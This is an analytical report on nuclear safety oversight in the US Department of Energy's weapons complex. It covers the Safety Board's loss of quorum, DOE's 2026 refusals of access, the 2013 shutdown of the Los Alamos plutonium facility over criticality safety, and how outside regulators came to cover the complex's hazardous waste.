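The Board has issued roughly 60 formal recommendations since 1990, most of them in its first decade. It now works mainly through letters. In fiscal year 2024 it sent DOE 20 letters with technical reports that identified safety issues, and ten included a reporting requirement, according to GAO. In one, the Board questioned the design of a new plutonium plant at Savannah River, whose designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before receiving any dose. Other DOE plutonium plants did not rely on that assumption.

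Some of this advice has changed how DOE builds things. The Board found cast-iron parts in the fire-suppression piping at several sites, including Pantex. Cast iron is brittle, so an earthquake could break the pipes just as a fire was starting. The Board's *Improving Fire Protection at DOE's Defense Nuclear Facilities* reports that DOE alerted all its sites, and that DOE and its contractors later changed the construction specifications for projects at Hanford and Savannah River. This is the Board's account of its own success, but the new specifications are a concrete result, and DOE and its contractors adopted them without being ordered to.

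DOE has also rejected a recommendation, so older accounts saying that no Secretary has done so are out of date. The recommendation, 2019-2, concerned the Savannah River plants that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. The Board worried that a severe accident there, such as a fire after an earthquake, could give nearby workers a significant radiation dose.

The Board then resorted to its power to demand reports. In October 2023 it told DOE to report every year on its progress in upgrading the safety systems at the tritium plants, but it did not receive the report due on April 4, 2026.

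Recommendations that DOE accepts can also stall. In Recommendation 2020-1, the Board called for clearer and stronger nuclear safety requirements because it thought DOE's existing rules were too weak to ensure consistent protection. DOE promised a new order on safety bases in its implementation plan, and experts from the department, industry and the Board helped to draft the order. It was due in December 2024, according to a report to Congress by the Board's only remaining member (Lee, 2026). In May 2025, DOE told the Board it could not estimate when the order would be ready. That October, DOE set out Project Velocity, whose aim was the opposite of Recommendation 2020-1's.

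The Board's other source of influence is publicity. Its resident inspectors cover five of the ten sites and write weekly reports, while engineers who visit the other five write monthly ones. The Board posts all the reports online, and reporters use them. Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) relied on a Board report for its account of a fire at Los Alamos on June 15, 2026. The inspectors had raised concerns that most gloveboxes in the plutonium facility lacked automatic fire suppression, and that several similar, preventable incidents had happened there in recent years.

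Without these reports, outsiders would often learn about such events only if DOE or a contractor chose to announce them. Publicity also makes it harder for managers to treat repeated fires as a surprise. But DOE can agree fully with a report and still spend its money on something other than new equipment.

### How the Board came down to one member

The Board needs three members for a quorum. When its chair's term ended in January 2025, only two remained, Thomas Summers and Patricia Lee. The Board had lacked a quorum once before, from October 2023 to July 2024, and had not had all five members since 2017.

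Losing the quorum did not immediately end the Board's formal powers. Since December 2022 the law has let the chair run the Board for up to a year without a quorum, in consultation with another member. If that member agrees, the chair can issue recommendations and open investigations, starting 30 days after notifying Congress of the missing quorum. The Los Alamos transport recommendation dates from the first period without a quorum, so the Board must have issued it this way.

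Summers's term expired in October 2025. Until 2019, a member could stay until a successor took office. Congress changed that rule after reviews in 2018 found that feuding among the members had damaged the agency and staff morale. Members must now leave when their terms expire unless their departure would make the Board lose its quorum. The Board already lacked a quorum in October 2025, so the exception did not apply and Summers had to leave.

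Under the U.S. Code, the Board could still make recommendations after January 2025 if its two members agreed. It lost that power in October 2025, when Lee became the only member. The one-year arrangement that let two members act would have expired in January 2026 anyway, so restoring the power now requires a quorum of three.

| | Two members, January to October 2025 | One member, since October 2025 |
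|---|---|---|
| Formal recommendations | Yes, if both agreed and after the 30-day wait | No |
| New formal investigations | Yes, on the same terms | No |
| Hearings | Yes | Yes on the wording of the statute, though officials told GAO otherwise |
| New binding reporting requirements | Yes | Doubtful |
| Right of access to sites and information | Yes | Yes, though some DOE officials disagree |
| Resident inspectors and site reports | Yes | Yes |

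Lee can probably hold a hearing alone, because the quorum clause allows fewer than three members to hold hearings and sets no time limit on this. GAO reported that a Board with one member would be unable to hold them, which is what Board officials had told its auditors. Compelling witnesses to attend would be harder, because only the chair or a member whom the chair designates can sign a subpoena, and Lee signs her letters as "Board Member". The Board has stated that it delegated some of the chair's authority before Summers left, but a reluctant witness could contest whether that is enough for a valid subpoena.

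The American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) quoted the agency's promise that its staff would continue independent oversight at the sites, and the weekly reports kept appearing in 2026. But Board officials worried that DOE would take the agency's letters less seriously without a full panel of experts behind them.

The President has 180 days after a term expires to nominate a replacement or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Senate must then approve the nominee, and the whole process took more than a year for Summers and Lee. In July 2026 Lee's name was still the only one on the Board's letterhead. She had joined nearly two years into a five-year term, and the law bars her from a second. Congress has not relaxed the quorum rule either. Counsel Stack's *Establishment*, a copy of the statute current through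 Public Law 119-99, lists no amendment after December 2022.

### The first fight over access

For most of its first three decades, the Board got the information it asked for with little trouble. But in 2018 the department claimed the right, in DOE Order 140.1, to decide what access the Board needed and to withhold drafts and internal deliberations.

Congress responded in December 2019 by allowing the Secretary to refuse information only if the person asking lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their duties. Both the Board and the Secretary must now report written refusals to Congress twice a year, and the Secretary must give reasons. Congress also forbade the Board to publish legally protected information, "including deliberative process information". That ban would have little purpose if DOE could keep such information from the Board.

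DOE issued a revised order in June 2020, but the two agencies still disagreed about what it meant. GAO urged them to write down a common understanding, and Congress directed them to do so. They signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022 and, a few months later, a supplementary agreement on routine matters such as access to meetings and databases.

### A fire system 1,000 feet underground

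The arrangement was failing by the autumn of 2025, when the Board complained about a laboratory about 1,000 feet beneath the Nevada National Security Site. At the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE), NNSA sets off high explosives attached to plutonium or similar material, in packages designed to prevent a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. NNSA uses the results to help judge the condition of the nuclear weapons stockpile.

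A steel vessel contains the blast during an experiment. The risk comes before the package of explosives and plutonium goes into the vessel, because DOE sets no limit on how long it can sit outside. A fire, a falling object or stray electricity could set off the explosives and turn the plutonium into airborne particles. An earthquake could bring down equipment and start a fire. Without any controls, the calculated dose to the public is close to DOE's 25-rem guideline, and a worker 100 metres away could receive more than 100 rem.

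The approved safety design therefore relied on a system that would put out fires with nitrogen and a fine water mist, including during and after an earthquake. The contractor counted on it in 20 accident scenarios across two new test areas. NNSA had planned since 2012 to install a fire-extinguishing system in the laboratory. In 2023, after an employee of its Nevada field office filed a formal dissent about the mist system, an NNSA team compared the alternatives. The team decided that NNSA could justify having no system only if no suitable one existed, there was no fire hazard or the national need was too urgent to wait. It found that none of these applied and chose the mist system.

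On April 7, 2025, NNSA's acting administrator ordered the designers to stop work on the system. The contractor proposed more escape routes, refuges and fire barriers instead. That September, NNSA approved an exemption from the requirement for automatic fire suppression, on condition that the contractor complete further fire modelling by April 2027.

NNSA's reasons for the change were that nitrogen can suffocate people in a tunnel and that the nozzles were difficult to maintain. In a letter to the Secretary of Energy that October, DNFSB (2025) replied that alarms and a delay before the gas discharged would give workers time to leave, and that the maintenance was largely visual inspection. It welcomed the new escape routes, but its main objection was that nothing in the new plan would put out a fire too large for a portable extinguisher. Such a fire could keep burning towards the explosives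 even if every worker escaped.

The objection is strong because NNSA dropped the system about 18 months before the deadline for the modelling that might show whether the laboratory could safely do without it. The modelling may still support the decision, or NNSA may add other controls.

Lee told Congress that the Board's staff tried repeatedly over five months to discuss all this with NNSA, and that NNSA approved the exemption while they were still waiting. An adviser with no veto can influence a decision only by reaching the decision-maker in time. NNSA decided before the staff could complete their review, so it did not have to reject the Board's advice.

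### The memorandum of March 10, 2026

In January 2026 Lee reported delays but no formal refusals. Later that month NNSA refused to readmit the Board's staff to a regular call in which NNSA sites discuss safety problems, and stopped sending them reports from its Nevada field office.

On March 10, two senior officials, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the Office of Environmental Management, sent written instructions to the managers of DOE's field offices. Managers who thought a request from the Board might exceed its legal authority, or who were unsure, were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters and its lawyers. They were also to withhold drafts of safety standards. Field offices could disregard any attempt by the Board's staff to direct operations on the spot.

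The next day, NNSA suspended its cooperation with a review of the electrical testers at Pantex. Technicians connect these testers to nuclear explosives when assembling, dismantling or refurbishing the explosives. A faulty tester could send electricity into the explosive, or indicate that one of the weapon's safety components works when it doesn't. The plant's safety basis relies on the programme that controls the testers.

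The Board's staff asked NNSA headquarters, Pantex and Sandia National Laboratories for 33 documents. NNSA supported two rounds of discussions, in January and February, then paused to consider whether the review fell within the Board's jurisdiction. It had not announced a conclusion by July, and the Board could not carry out the review.

On April 29, in the letter that made the March memorandum public, DNFSB (2026) asked the Secretary to answer its legal objections and either grant or formally deny the outstanding requests by May 30. The Secretary did not reply.

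### Eight refusals

On July 10, DNFSB (2026) reported to Congress eight explicit denials of access and called its access problems the most significant in its history. Four of the denials concerned reports, schedules and meetings about work at the Nevada site. The others concerned the safety call, weekly highlights from the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee, planning sessions for infrastructure upgrades, and a set of technical reviews from NNSA headquarters.

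Some of these refusals were partial. NNSA provided the slides from the safety call, for instance, and resumed sending some of the Nevada reports with passages blacked out. The Board replied that slides leave out much of what people say on a call, and that the blacked-out passages could matter to the safety of the nuclear buildings.

The technical reviews were probably the most important documents on the list. NNSA's experts had written them to support the Pantex exemptions from Part 830, and the Board wanted to know whether the engineering behind those exemptions was sound. On June 2, NNSA refused to hand over the reviews because they were "intended strictly for internal purposes". Congress allows refusal on two grounds, and internal use is not one of them. Refusing on that basis would also block most of what a safety adviser needs to see, since departments rarely write engineering reviews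 for the public.

Other requests got no decision at all, and after long delays the Board began to count these as "constructive" denials. They included:

- a draft plan to speed up the production of plutonium pits, which NNSA had asked for under a charter that mentioned reducing safety basis requirements;
- a finished study of pit production by DOE's own Office of Enterprise Assessments;
- the Secretary's memo on abandoning ALARA;
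- drafts of the new rules on workers' radiation exposure.

DOE had also stopped using the system through which the Board and the department's own safety experts commented on draft orders, while Project Velocity was reviewing dozens of them. After workers at Pantex raised concerns about how the plant assured the quality of safety parts for nuclear explosives, the Board investigated and identified 19 possible improvements. DOE also missed its April 15, 2026 deadline to respond to the Board on this issue, and had still not responded by July.

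### Who decides what is necessary

Both agencies rely on the same few sentences of law. DOE's argument starts from the Board's role as an adviser with a limited subject. The Board has a right of access so that it can carry out its statutory responsibilities, so the right doesn't cover requests about anything else. Those responsibilities exclude weapons safety, and many buildings at DOE sites are not defence nuclear facilities. McConnell and Sosson argued that the Board may review only the standards "currently applicable" at a site, which would rule out drafts. They also wanted to keep advice to the President and the Secretary private, and officials do argue more freely about a draft when outsiders aren't reading it.

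The Board argues that Congress left the judgement to it with the words "as the Board considers necessary", and that in 2019 Congress limited the Secretary's power of refusal to two questions about the individual asking. The Board also points out that the March memorandum left out the second half of the weapons exclusion, the next sentence of the statute, which entitles the Board to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work.

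The Board has much the better argument about drafts and weapons information, because DOE's reading would leave parts of the statute with almost no effect. DOE has a stronger case about the limits of the Board's jurisdiction, since the Board could hardly demand a solar energy programme's files merely by declaring them necessary. But a tester that technicians attach to a nuclear explosive, under a programme listed in the plant's safety basis, is well within the Board's jurisdiction. Even where jurisdiction is unclear, the statute doesn't obviously allow DOE to stop cooperating for months while it decides.

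Some career officials at DOE said instead that they left requests unanswered because the Board had no quorum. The Board replied that the Secretary's duty to cooperate doesn't depend on one. The statute supports the Board, since its section on access doesn't mention a quorum. The officials have a better case against reporting requirements that the Board has set since losing its second member. GAO understood the statute to leave the Board with little more than non-binding advice after a year without a quorum. But that wouldn't excuse DOE from older requirements. DOE also missed an annual report on preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions, which the Board had required since January 2022, when it still had a quorum.

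No one has an easy way to settle the dispute. The Board and DOE are both executive agencies, so a lawsuit between them would conflict with the Justice Department's view that the President should resolve such disputes. The Board's acting general counsel raised the legal objections with DOE's lawyers on March 18 and had received no answer by the end of April. The remaining option is Congress, which could hold hearings, make funds conditional on access, or amend the statute. It has already rewritten the access rules once to reject many of the same arguments.

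### The Savannah River laboratory fire

On October 28, 2026, a fire broke out at Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina. SRS Watch, an advocacy group that monitors the site, reported that the fire involved a radiological release. The group noted that the Board had warned about fire suppression there, and it complained that the site's managers would not discuss the Board's recommendations on the subject.

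Inspectors had found fire protection problems at the laboratory before. The Department of Energy's own *Independent Assessment of the Fire Protection Program* (2023) judged the programme comprehensive and the federal oversight effective, but listed numerous weaknesses in practice. For example, after a fire door failed a test, one contractor did not log the failure in the site's tracking system, and another neither listed the door as impaired nor took precautions to compensate.

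The Board's inspectors described another lapse in DNFSB's *Savannah River Site Activity Report for Week Ending March 6, 2026* (2026). Someone had removed several ceiling tiles during renovation of the laboratory's glass shop, which affected a safety system. A shift manager and a fire protection engineer noticed only when they walked through the shop after an employee asked for access to work there. The door and the tiles may have been unrelated to the October fire, but they gave DOE reason to check the laboratory's fire protection closely before it happened.

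The Board can still do a fair amount about such a fire. Its inspectors at Savannah River can visit the scene, question the people involved and publish an account independent of the contractor's. Its engineers can compare the event with fires at other sites, and Lee can write to the Secretary or try to hold a hearing.

With a quorum, the Board would have a duty to investigate if it found that the fire had harmed or might harm public safety. It could then issue a formal recommendation that the Secretary would have to answer in public. Lee cannot start either process on her own. The inspectors may also wait longer for answers than they once did, because the managers of both DOE field offices at Savannah River received the March memorandum. Under it, they must withhold anything they doubt the Board has authority to request, and consult headquarters.

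## The shutdown of the Los Alamos plutonium facility

In June 2013 Los Alamos National Laboratory stopped most of the work in PF-4, the building where the United States makes and tests plutonium pits. Some of that work had still not resumed four years later. No outside regulator had the power to order the shutdown.

### How plutonium goes critical

When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small piece of plutonium, most of the neutrons escape through the surface. If 100 splits lead to only 90 more, and those to 81, the reaction dies out. As plutonium accumulates in one place, a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. Once 100 splits lead to at least 100 more, the reaction keeps itself going and the plutonium is "critical". It then gives off an intense burst of radiation that can kill anyone close by, usually without much of an explosion.

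The danger of a criticality accident depends on the amount of plutonium, its shape and spacing, and anything nearby that slows neutrons or reflects them back, such as water or a human hand. This makes the right response hard to guess. Don Nichols, a former NNSA safety chief, described an operator who saw a liquid going critical in a stirring machine and switched the stirrer off, which made things worse.

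The Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017) reports at least 60 such accidents worldwide, with 21 deaths. Three of those killed were Los Alamos workers, who died in 1945, 1946 and 1958.

### Eight rods and a photograph

On August 11, 2011, a technician in PF-4 placed eight plutonium rods side by side in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall, so that a colleague could photograph them. He had no permission to use that glovebox, and he exceeded its posted plutonium limit by about 25 percent. A supervisor saw the rods and told a technician to move them apart. The rules required everyone to leave the room and specialists to work out a safe way to separate the rods, because reaching in could have started a chain reaction. Other people in the room kept working.

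The Center for Public Integrity called this a near-disaster and reported that a few more rods would have set off a chain reaction. The technician was 25 percent over the posted limit, which includes a safety margin below the point of criticality. But Doug Bowen, then the laboratory's top criticality safety expert, pointed out that people who had already ignored the limit could easily have brought in more plutonium for the picture. He got the call about 90 minutes after the supervisor found the rods, and he believed that managers had delayed it because they feared headlines.

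Bowen said that 12 of the 14 criticality safety staff left within about a year and a half. He blamed managers who cared more about output, especially one who, he said, kept telling him that the laboratory didn't need a criticality safety programme. That manager did not respond to the Center's requests for comment. Bowen was not a neutral witness, but Nichols also blamed the departures on mismanagement, and a DOE expert group reported in April 2012 that the specialists "had lost trust in their line management".

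### Eight years of findings

The laboratory's criticality programme had problems well before the photograph. In July 2013 the Board's chairman sent the Secretary of Energy a staff report that traced them to 2005 (Winokur, 2013). That year NNSA found that the programme relied on a few experts' knowledge and did not meet DOE requirements or industry standards. The laboratory's new contractor, a consortium of three companies and the University of California, drew up an improvement plan in 2006. The plan's main aim was a proper written evaluation for every operation with plutonium or similar material, showing that the work would stay safe even if something went wrong.

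Later in 2006 the Board concluded that the laboratory had 10 criticality engineers and needed more than three times that many. A laboratory manager replied that Los Alamos did not believe an accidental criticality was "credible".

In 2007, after the Board's staff raised concerns about PF-4's storage vault, the contractor found that the loading it had authorized there could go critical. It suspended operations for about a month. Experts then reviewed each operation's limits and set cautious ones, meant to last until the written evaluations were ready. NNSA's field office accepted this arrangement, and work resumed. In 2013, 110 of PF-4's 419 operations still had no evaluation.

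By then everyone with the power to stop the work knew about the problem. The Board's staff reported that the contractor, the field office and NNSA headquarters had all acknowledged that the programme did not comply. The field office had sent the contractor comments on 150 evaluations that fell short of requirements. The laboratory's own criticality programme document stated that when an essential element was inadequate, the only safe course was "not to perform operations" until it was fixed.

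The contractor's director could have stopped work at any time, and so could NNSA or the Secretary. The Board could only write letters.

When staff from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board visited the plutonium facility, PF-4, in May 2013, the contractor had decided it needed 17 criticality safety analysts. It had two full-time and two part-time qualified analysts, plus three part-time subcontractors. Operators mostly worked from signs on the gloveboxes instead of written procedures. In one glovebox, the Board's staff found a container of plutonium or similar material in a spot with no approved limit. At a meeting about it the next day, several production managers and material handlers argued that it shouldn't count as an infraction. PF-4 had 15 criticality infractions in the first half of 2013, as many as in all of 2012, and federal overseers and the Board's staff had found six of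 them.

### A telephone call from Washington

In a brief account to the Board, the National Nuclear Security Administration (2013) said that the laboratory's director had paused work on June 27 as a precaution, because of "shared laboratory and federal concerns".

Neile Miller, then NNSA's acting head, later gave a fuller account in the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017). Four federal safety experts warned her that Los Alamos no longer had enough people who knew how to prevent a criticality accident. She phoned the director, Charles McMillan, and recommended that he shut down the plutonium operations immediately. She said he was "reluctant" because he thought he could fix the problems while work continued, but he agreed during the call. The shutdown took effect within a day.

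McMillan declined to be interviewed, so this account of the conversation comes from only one side, but it fits the dates in the Board's file. On June 20, a week before the pause, the contractor had promised the field office a plan to repair the programme by October 1, with no general halt in the meantime.

That December NNSA also promised to find out why poor performance had "persisted for so long" before it and the laboratory took decisive action.

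### A slow restart

McMillan told employees that the pause would last less than a year. The laboratory had to restart about 300 operations. For each one, staff checked the criticality limits, walked through the written procedure to see whether it could be followed, corrected it, and asked the director or a senior manager to approve the restart. In November 2013 McMillan let his managers approve some operations involving no more than 520 grams of material. The shortage of criticality specialists limited how quickly most of the others could restart.

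Riskier work also had to pass readiness reviews by the laboratory's managers, the contractor and a federal team. Federal teams reviewed some machining work in June 2015 and part of the pit work that November.

A separate office within the U.S. Department of Energy observed both reviews, and its *Office of Enterprise Assessments Review of the Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2016) judged that the restarted work was safe. Operators told the office's reviewers that the new checks were no burden and that they should have worked that way from the start. But the safety margin came largely from handling less plutonium at a time. Full compliance was still years away, and the contractor had cut the resources for maintaining the improvements so it could restart more work.

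The reviewers also described a waste drum that held more than the 200 grams assumed in its paperwork. Staff discovered this only when they measured the drum, after it had stood in an area where drums touched one another.

In March 2017 NNSA's administrator announced that PF-4 had resumed all its plutonium activities. But in June the head of the agency's Los Alamos office said NNSA had not yet let the laboratory resume work with plutonium liquids, the kind of work used to purify metal from old warheads. Early that year the laboratory had 10 fully qualified criticality engineers and needed 27.

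### What the contractor lost

NNSA had a chance to penalize the contractor before the shutdown. For fiscal year 2012, the contractor earned 68 percent of its at-risk fee, the part that depends on performance, and was initially denied another year on its contract in its evaluation. Severance (2013), in *Lab received NNSA waiver*, reported that the contractor got the extra year through a one-time waiver. Miller, the official who granted the waiver, called for the shutdown about six months later.

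The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2013), the next year's evaluation, covered the shutdown. It blamed "management inattention and delay" for the decline in criticality safety, and also rated the contractor's weapons work "very good". The contractor earned $34.1 million of a possible $41.7 million in at-risk fees (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014, *NNSA RELEASES DETAILED FY 2013 FEE INFO FOR WEAPONS COMPLEX SITES*), but this time it got no extension. All its shortcomings together lost it $7.6 million in fees, less than the cost of six days' shutdown at the laboratory's own estimate of up to $1.36 million a day in lost productivity.

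The big reduction came in fiscal year 2014, when the contractor received $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million fee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). As the headline suggests, most of the cut was for the waste drum that burst underground that year.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) cited the contractor for the criticality failures on August 25, 2015, more than two years after the pause. Its *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2015) listed one violation at the highest severity level and five at the next. The agency imposed no fine, citing the contractor's corrective work and the earlier fee cuts, most of which were for a different accident.

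Accounts of a fine for these violations conflict. The Center for Public Integrity wrote that NNSA threatened a fine of more than half a million dollars and then dropped it, and a database kept by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate penalties, lists $560,000. But *DOE Issues Preliminary Notice of Violation to LANS for Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) quotes the notice as proposing no civil penalty. Officials may have calculated a sum before deciding to waive it.

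An earlier Los Alamos fine had also gone unpaid. In 2004 NNSA proposed a $770,000 fine for workers' exposure to toxic vapours and other failures, but the notice's subject line included the words "Waived by Statute" because the law then exempted the University of California, which was the laboratory's sole operator.

### Production pressure, or an operator that stopped itself

There is good evidence that production pressure weakened safety at PF-4. The contractor's bonuses depended partly on weapons deadlines. A 2013 laboratory study found that gloveboxes leaked nearly three times a month, sometimes because people were rushing to meet deadlines. Experts commissioned by the laboratory that year listed nine weaknesses in its safety culture and traced them to a "production focus".

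Pressure explains only part of the delay. Criticality engineers are scarce, and a new one needs about 18 months to qualify and up to five years to become proficient. Even a laboratory with no deadlines would have struggled to replace 12 of them quickly. But according to Bowen and Nichols, bad management had driven those engineers out.

The shutdown also needed no outside order. McMillan ordered it, and Miller pressed him to do so even though her agency needed the pits. An agency that cared only about production would have let the work continue. The shutdown disrupted the weapons programme considerably, and Los Alamos missed 29 planned tests of existing pits.

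However, the operator stopped itself only if the operator is taken to be DOE as a whole. According to Miller, the contractor running the building wanted to keep operating until its customer called. The Board's staff had also inspected PF-4 a month earlier and questioned the laboratory again on June 19. Miller credited the four federal experts, so it is hard to say how much the Board's visit contributed.

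Self-regulation did eventually stop the work, but only eight years after NNSA first found the programme deficient, when most of the specialists had left. A licensing body would not have needed the plutonium pits the facility made, and it could have refused to let operations that lacked evaluations resume in 2007. It might still have accepted the same temporary limits.

### Earthquake and fire

PF-4 also sits above an active seismic zone. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2009-2 to the Secretary of Energy* (October 26, 2009) called for urgent action on the danger that an earthquake would start a large fire there. The calculated public dose from such a fire was more than 100 times DOE's 25-rem guideline, even after allowing for the building's safety systems.

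The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) accepted the recommendation on February 2, 2010, and produced a plan that July, according to the chronology in its *Recommendation 2009-2, Los Alamos National Laboratory Plutonium Facility Seismic Safety*. The building kept operating, which DOE could allow because its guideline is not a legal limit.

Engineers later identified ways that an earthquake could make the building collapse, and by late 2013 the laboratory had begun to strengthen it. In 2016 the laboratory removed nearly a quarter of the plutonium on the main floor. That alone would cut the dose by about a quarter, so most of the improvement since 2009 must have come from other controls or revised calculations.

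The Board closed the recommendation on January 3, 2017. In June, the Center for Public Integrity reported that the risk had exceeded federal guidelines "until recently". But work remained, and the administration had just asked for $14 million to strengthen the building's firewalls and sprinklers in 2018.

### More pits from the same building

DOE opened the Los Alamos contract to competition, and Triad National Security took over in 2018. Triad missed nearly 45 percent of its potential award fee for fiscal year 2019 because of weak safety performance, according to Leone's *NNSA Cites Frustrations With Kansas City, Los Alamos in 2019 Contractor Evaluations*.

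Criticality safety problems also continued. On February 11, 2021, workers put nuclear material where posted rules prohibited it and exceeded the mass limit, much as the technician with the rods had done ten years earlier. NNSA cited Triad in 2023 for this and three other events in 2021, according to the Los Alamos Reporter's *Triad hit by DOE with preliminary notice of violation*. No violation was rated at the highest severity level, and the notice again came about two years after the events.

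By 2026 NNSA wanted PF-4 to produce far more pits, at least 100 by the end of 2028. More production means more plutonium moving between gloveboxes and more operations for criticality engineers to evaluate. It also makes another long shutdown more expensive, which gives managers a reason to prevent the problems that would require one, but also a reason to delay a shutdown when it is needed.

The seismic and fire work was unfinished too. The Board still had doubts about the ventilation, and most gloveboxes still lacked automatic fire suppression.

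## Attempts to put the weapons complex under outside regulators

After the waste drum from Los Alamos burst underground in 2014, New Mexico's environment department proposed fines of about $54 million against DOE and its contractors for breaking hazardous-waste law. In 2015 DOE agreed to settle by paying for about $73 million of roads, water systems and other projects in the state. The criticality failures at PF-4 never led to a penalty from outside the federal government. New Mexico could act on the drum because it held hazardous chemicals as well as plutonium, but the state had no authority over the eight rods in the glovebox, which were purely nuclear material.

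In the 1980s and 1990s, reformers largely succeeded in putting the weapons complex's chemical waste under outside regulators, but they failed to do the same for its nuclear safety.

### How hazardous-waste law reached the weapons plants

In 1983 DOE disclosed that Y-12, the Tennessee plant that makes uranium parts for weapons, had lost or could not account for about 2.4 million pounds of mercury. The main federal hazardous-waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA), required federal agencies to follow the same rules as private companies. But RCRA does not apply where it is inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act, and DOE argued that under that act only DOE could regulate weapons plants.

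Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued Energy Secretary Donald Hodel. In April 1984, in *LEAF v. Hodel*, a federal judge in Tennessee held that the rules for ordinary chemical waste did not conflict with DOE's powers over nuclear material, so DOE had to seek the same permits as any chemical company.

The ruling did not cover nuclear material, which RCRA's definitions exclude. However, much of the weapons complex's waste contains both nuclear material and hazardous chemicals, and in 1987 DOE accepted that RCRA applied to the chemical part of this "mixed waste". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets qualified states run the hazardous-waste programme, so a state agency became the regulator at many weapons sites. This avoided one of the main obstacles to regulating DOE, because state regulators do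 not answer to the President and can take a federal department to court.

Federal prosecutors could also act against the contractors. On June 6, 1989, FBI and EPA agents searched Rocky Flats, the plant near Denver that then made the country's plutonium pits. They got in by arranging a meeting about a supposed eco-terrorist threat. The contractor, Rockwell International, had no sovereign immunity. In March 1992 it pleaded guilty to ten violations of hazardous-waste and water-pollution law and agreed to pay $18.5 million. The grand jurors had wanted to indict individuals at both Rockwell and DOE, but prosecutors charged none. They also did not charge DOE itself, which owned and funded the plant and supervised the work.

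Ohio sued DOE over Fernald, a uranium-processing plant near Cincinnati, and asked for fines for past violations. In April 1992, a six-justice majority of the Supreme Court ruled against the state in *Department of Energy v. Ohio*. It held that Congress, in the hazardous-waste and clean-water laws, had consented to "coercive" fines, which a court imposes to make an agency obey an order, but not to "punitive" fines for past violations. DOE could therefore avoid fines for years of pollution at a weapons plant if it stopped when a court ordered it to.

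Congress reversed that result for hazardous waste within six months. Both chambers had already passed versions of a bill in 1991, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Federal Facility Compliance Act on October 6, 1992. States and the EPA can now fine federal agencies under RCRA for past violations as well as continuing ones. The EPA can also issue orders to other federal agencies, though an agency may first raise its objections with the EPA administrator. The act required DOE to write a treatment plan for the mixed waste at each site and get it approved by the state or the EPA. DOE had a three-year grace period for stored mixed waste it could not treat.

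The Act has large gaps. The President can still exempt a facility for a year at a time if the country's "paramount interest" requires it. Congress also left the Supreme Court's reading of the Clean Water Act in place, so a state still can't use that law to punish a federal agency for a discharge that has already stopped.

Some people in the weapons complex thought the change was too abrupt. Noakes, who worked for a DOE contractor in Idaho, wrote in *Regulation and NRC Licensing of DOE Privatization Activities* that the transition had "consumed DOE's budget for the next foreseeable three decades". That is an exaggeration, and much of the money went to cleaning up contamination that somebody would have had to clean up anyway. But the experience persuaded DOE officials that any move to outside nuclear regulation should come in stages.

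### What a state can order at Hanford

Hanford, in Washington State, made nearly two-thirds of the plutonium for American weapons. It still has 56 million gallons of radioactive waste, most of it mixed with hazardous chemicals and stored in underground tanks. In May 1989 DOE, the EPA and the state's Department of Ecology signed the Tri-Party Agreement, which sets binding deadlines for the cleanup. The state can inspect the tanks, order repairs, and deny or attach conditions to a treatment plant's permit.

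It can also fine DOE for missing deadlines, but the fines are small compared with Hanford's cleanup budget of roughly $3 billion a year. The agreement allows up to $5,000 for the first week and $10,000 for each week after that, or about $515,000 for a year's delay. DOE can also argue that it missed a deadline because Congress didn't provide the funds.

The agreement originally called for DOE to start turning tank waste into glass in 1999, but it didn't start until October 2025. Washington State sued in 2008 and won a court-enforced schedule in 2010, which a judge extended in 2016. State regulation hasn't kept DOE on schedule, but it has forced DOE to negotiate each long delay with the state or defend it before a judge. At PF-4, by contrast, DOE could let a deficient criticality programme run for eight years without asking anyone.

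The state can also penalize DOE for withholding information. In January 2020 it fined the department $1 million for restricting access to cleanup data. The Board has a statutory right of access too, but when NNSA refused to give it documents in 2026, the Board could only report the refusals to Congress.

Washington State cannot regulate hazards that are purely radioactive. In 2004 its voters approved a measure to keep new waste out of Hanford until DOE had cleaned up the waste already there. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2008 because the Atomic Energy Act leaves the safety of radioactive material to the federal government.

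Two disputes at Hanford in 2026 show the difference between a state's power to withhold a permit and its power to advise. Cary reports in *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* that DOE decided on its own to remake the citizens' board that had advised DOE, the EPA and the state for more than 30 years. Local governments, tribes and environmental groups used to nominate their own members. Now the White House will choose about 20 people, who will no longer advise the state or the EPA. The board's chair welcomed the change because its consensus rule had kept the board from advising on some subjects. The state's Department of Ecology objected, but it could only urge DOE to reconsider. In the second dispute, DOE wants to set more of the tank waste in a concrete-like grout instead of glass. The state has agreed to some grouting but opposes a key project, and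 its opposition carries more weight here because treating the waste at Hanford requires state permits.

### Do governments obey outside regulators?

Hanford is an extreme case, so it is a poor guide to how governments usually behave under regulation. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared thousands of public and private facilities subject to the same environmental laws.

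They expected public facilities to do worse. A private utility can usually recover the cost of new equipment from its customers, while the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. A public body also has less to fear from breaking the rules. A fine hurts the same public the regulator is supposed to protect, and the EPA could not credibly threaten to shut down the Navy. Public bodies also have political allies. When environmental law blocked the Tellico Dam, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost before regulators and in the courts, then got an exemption from Congress.

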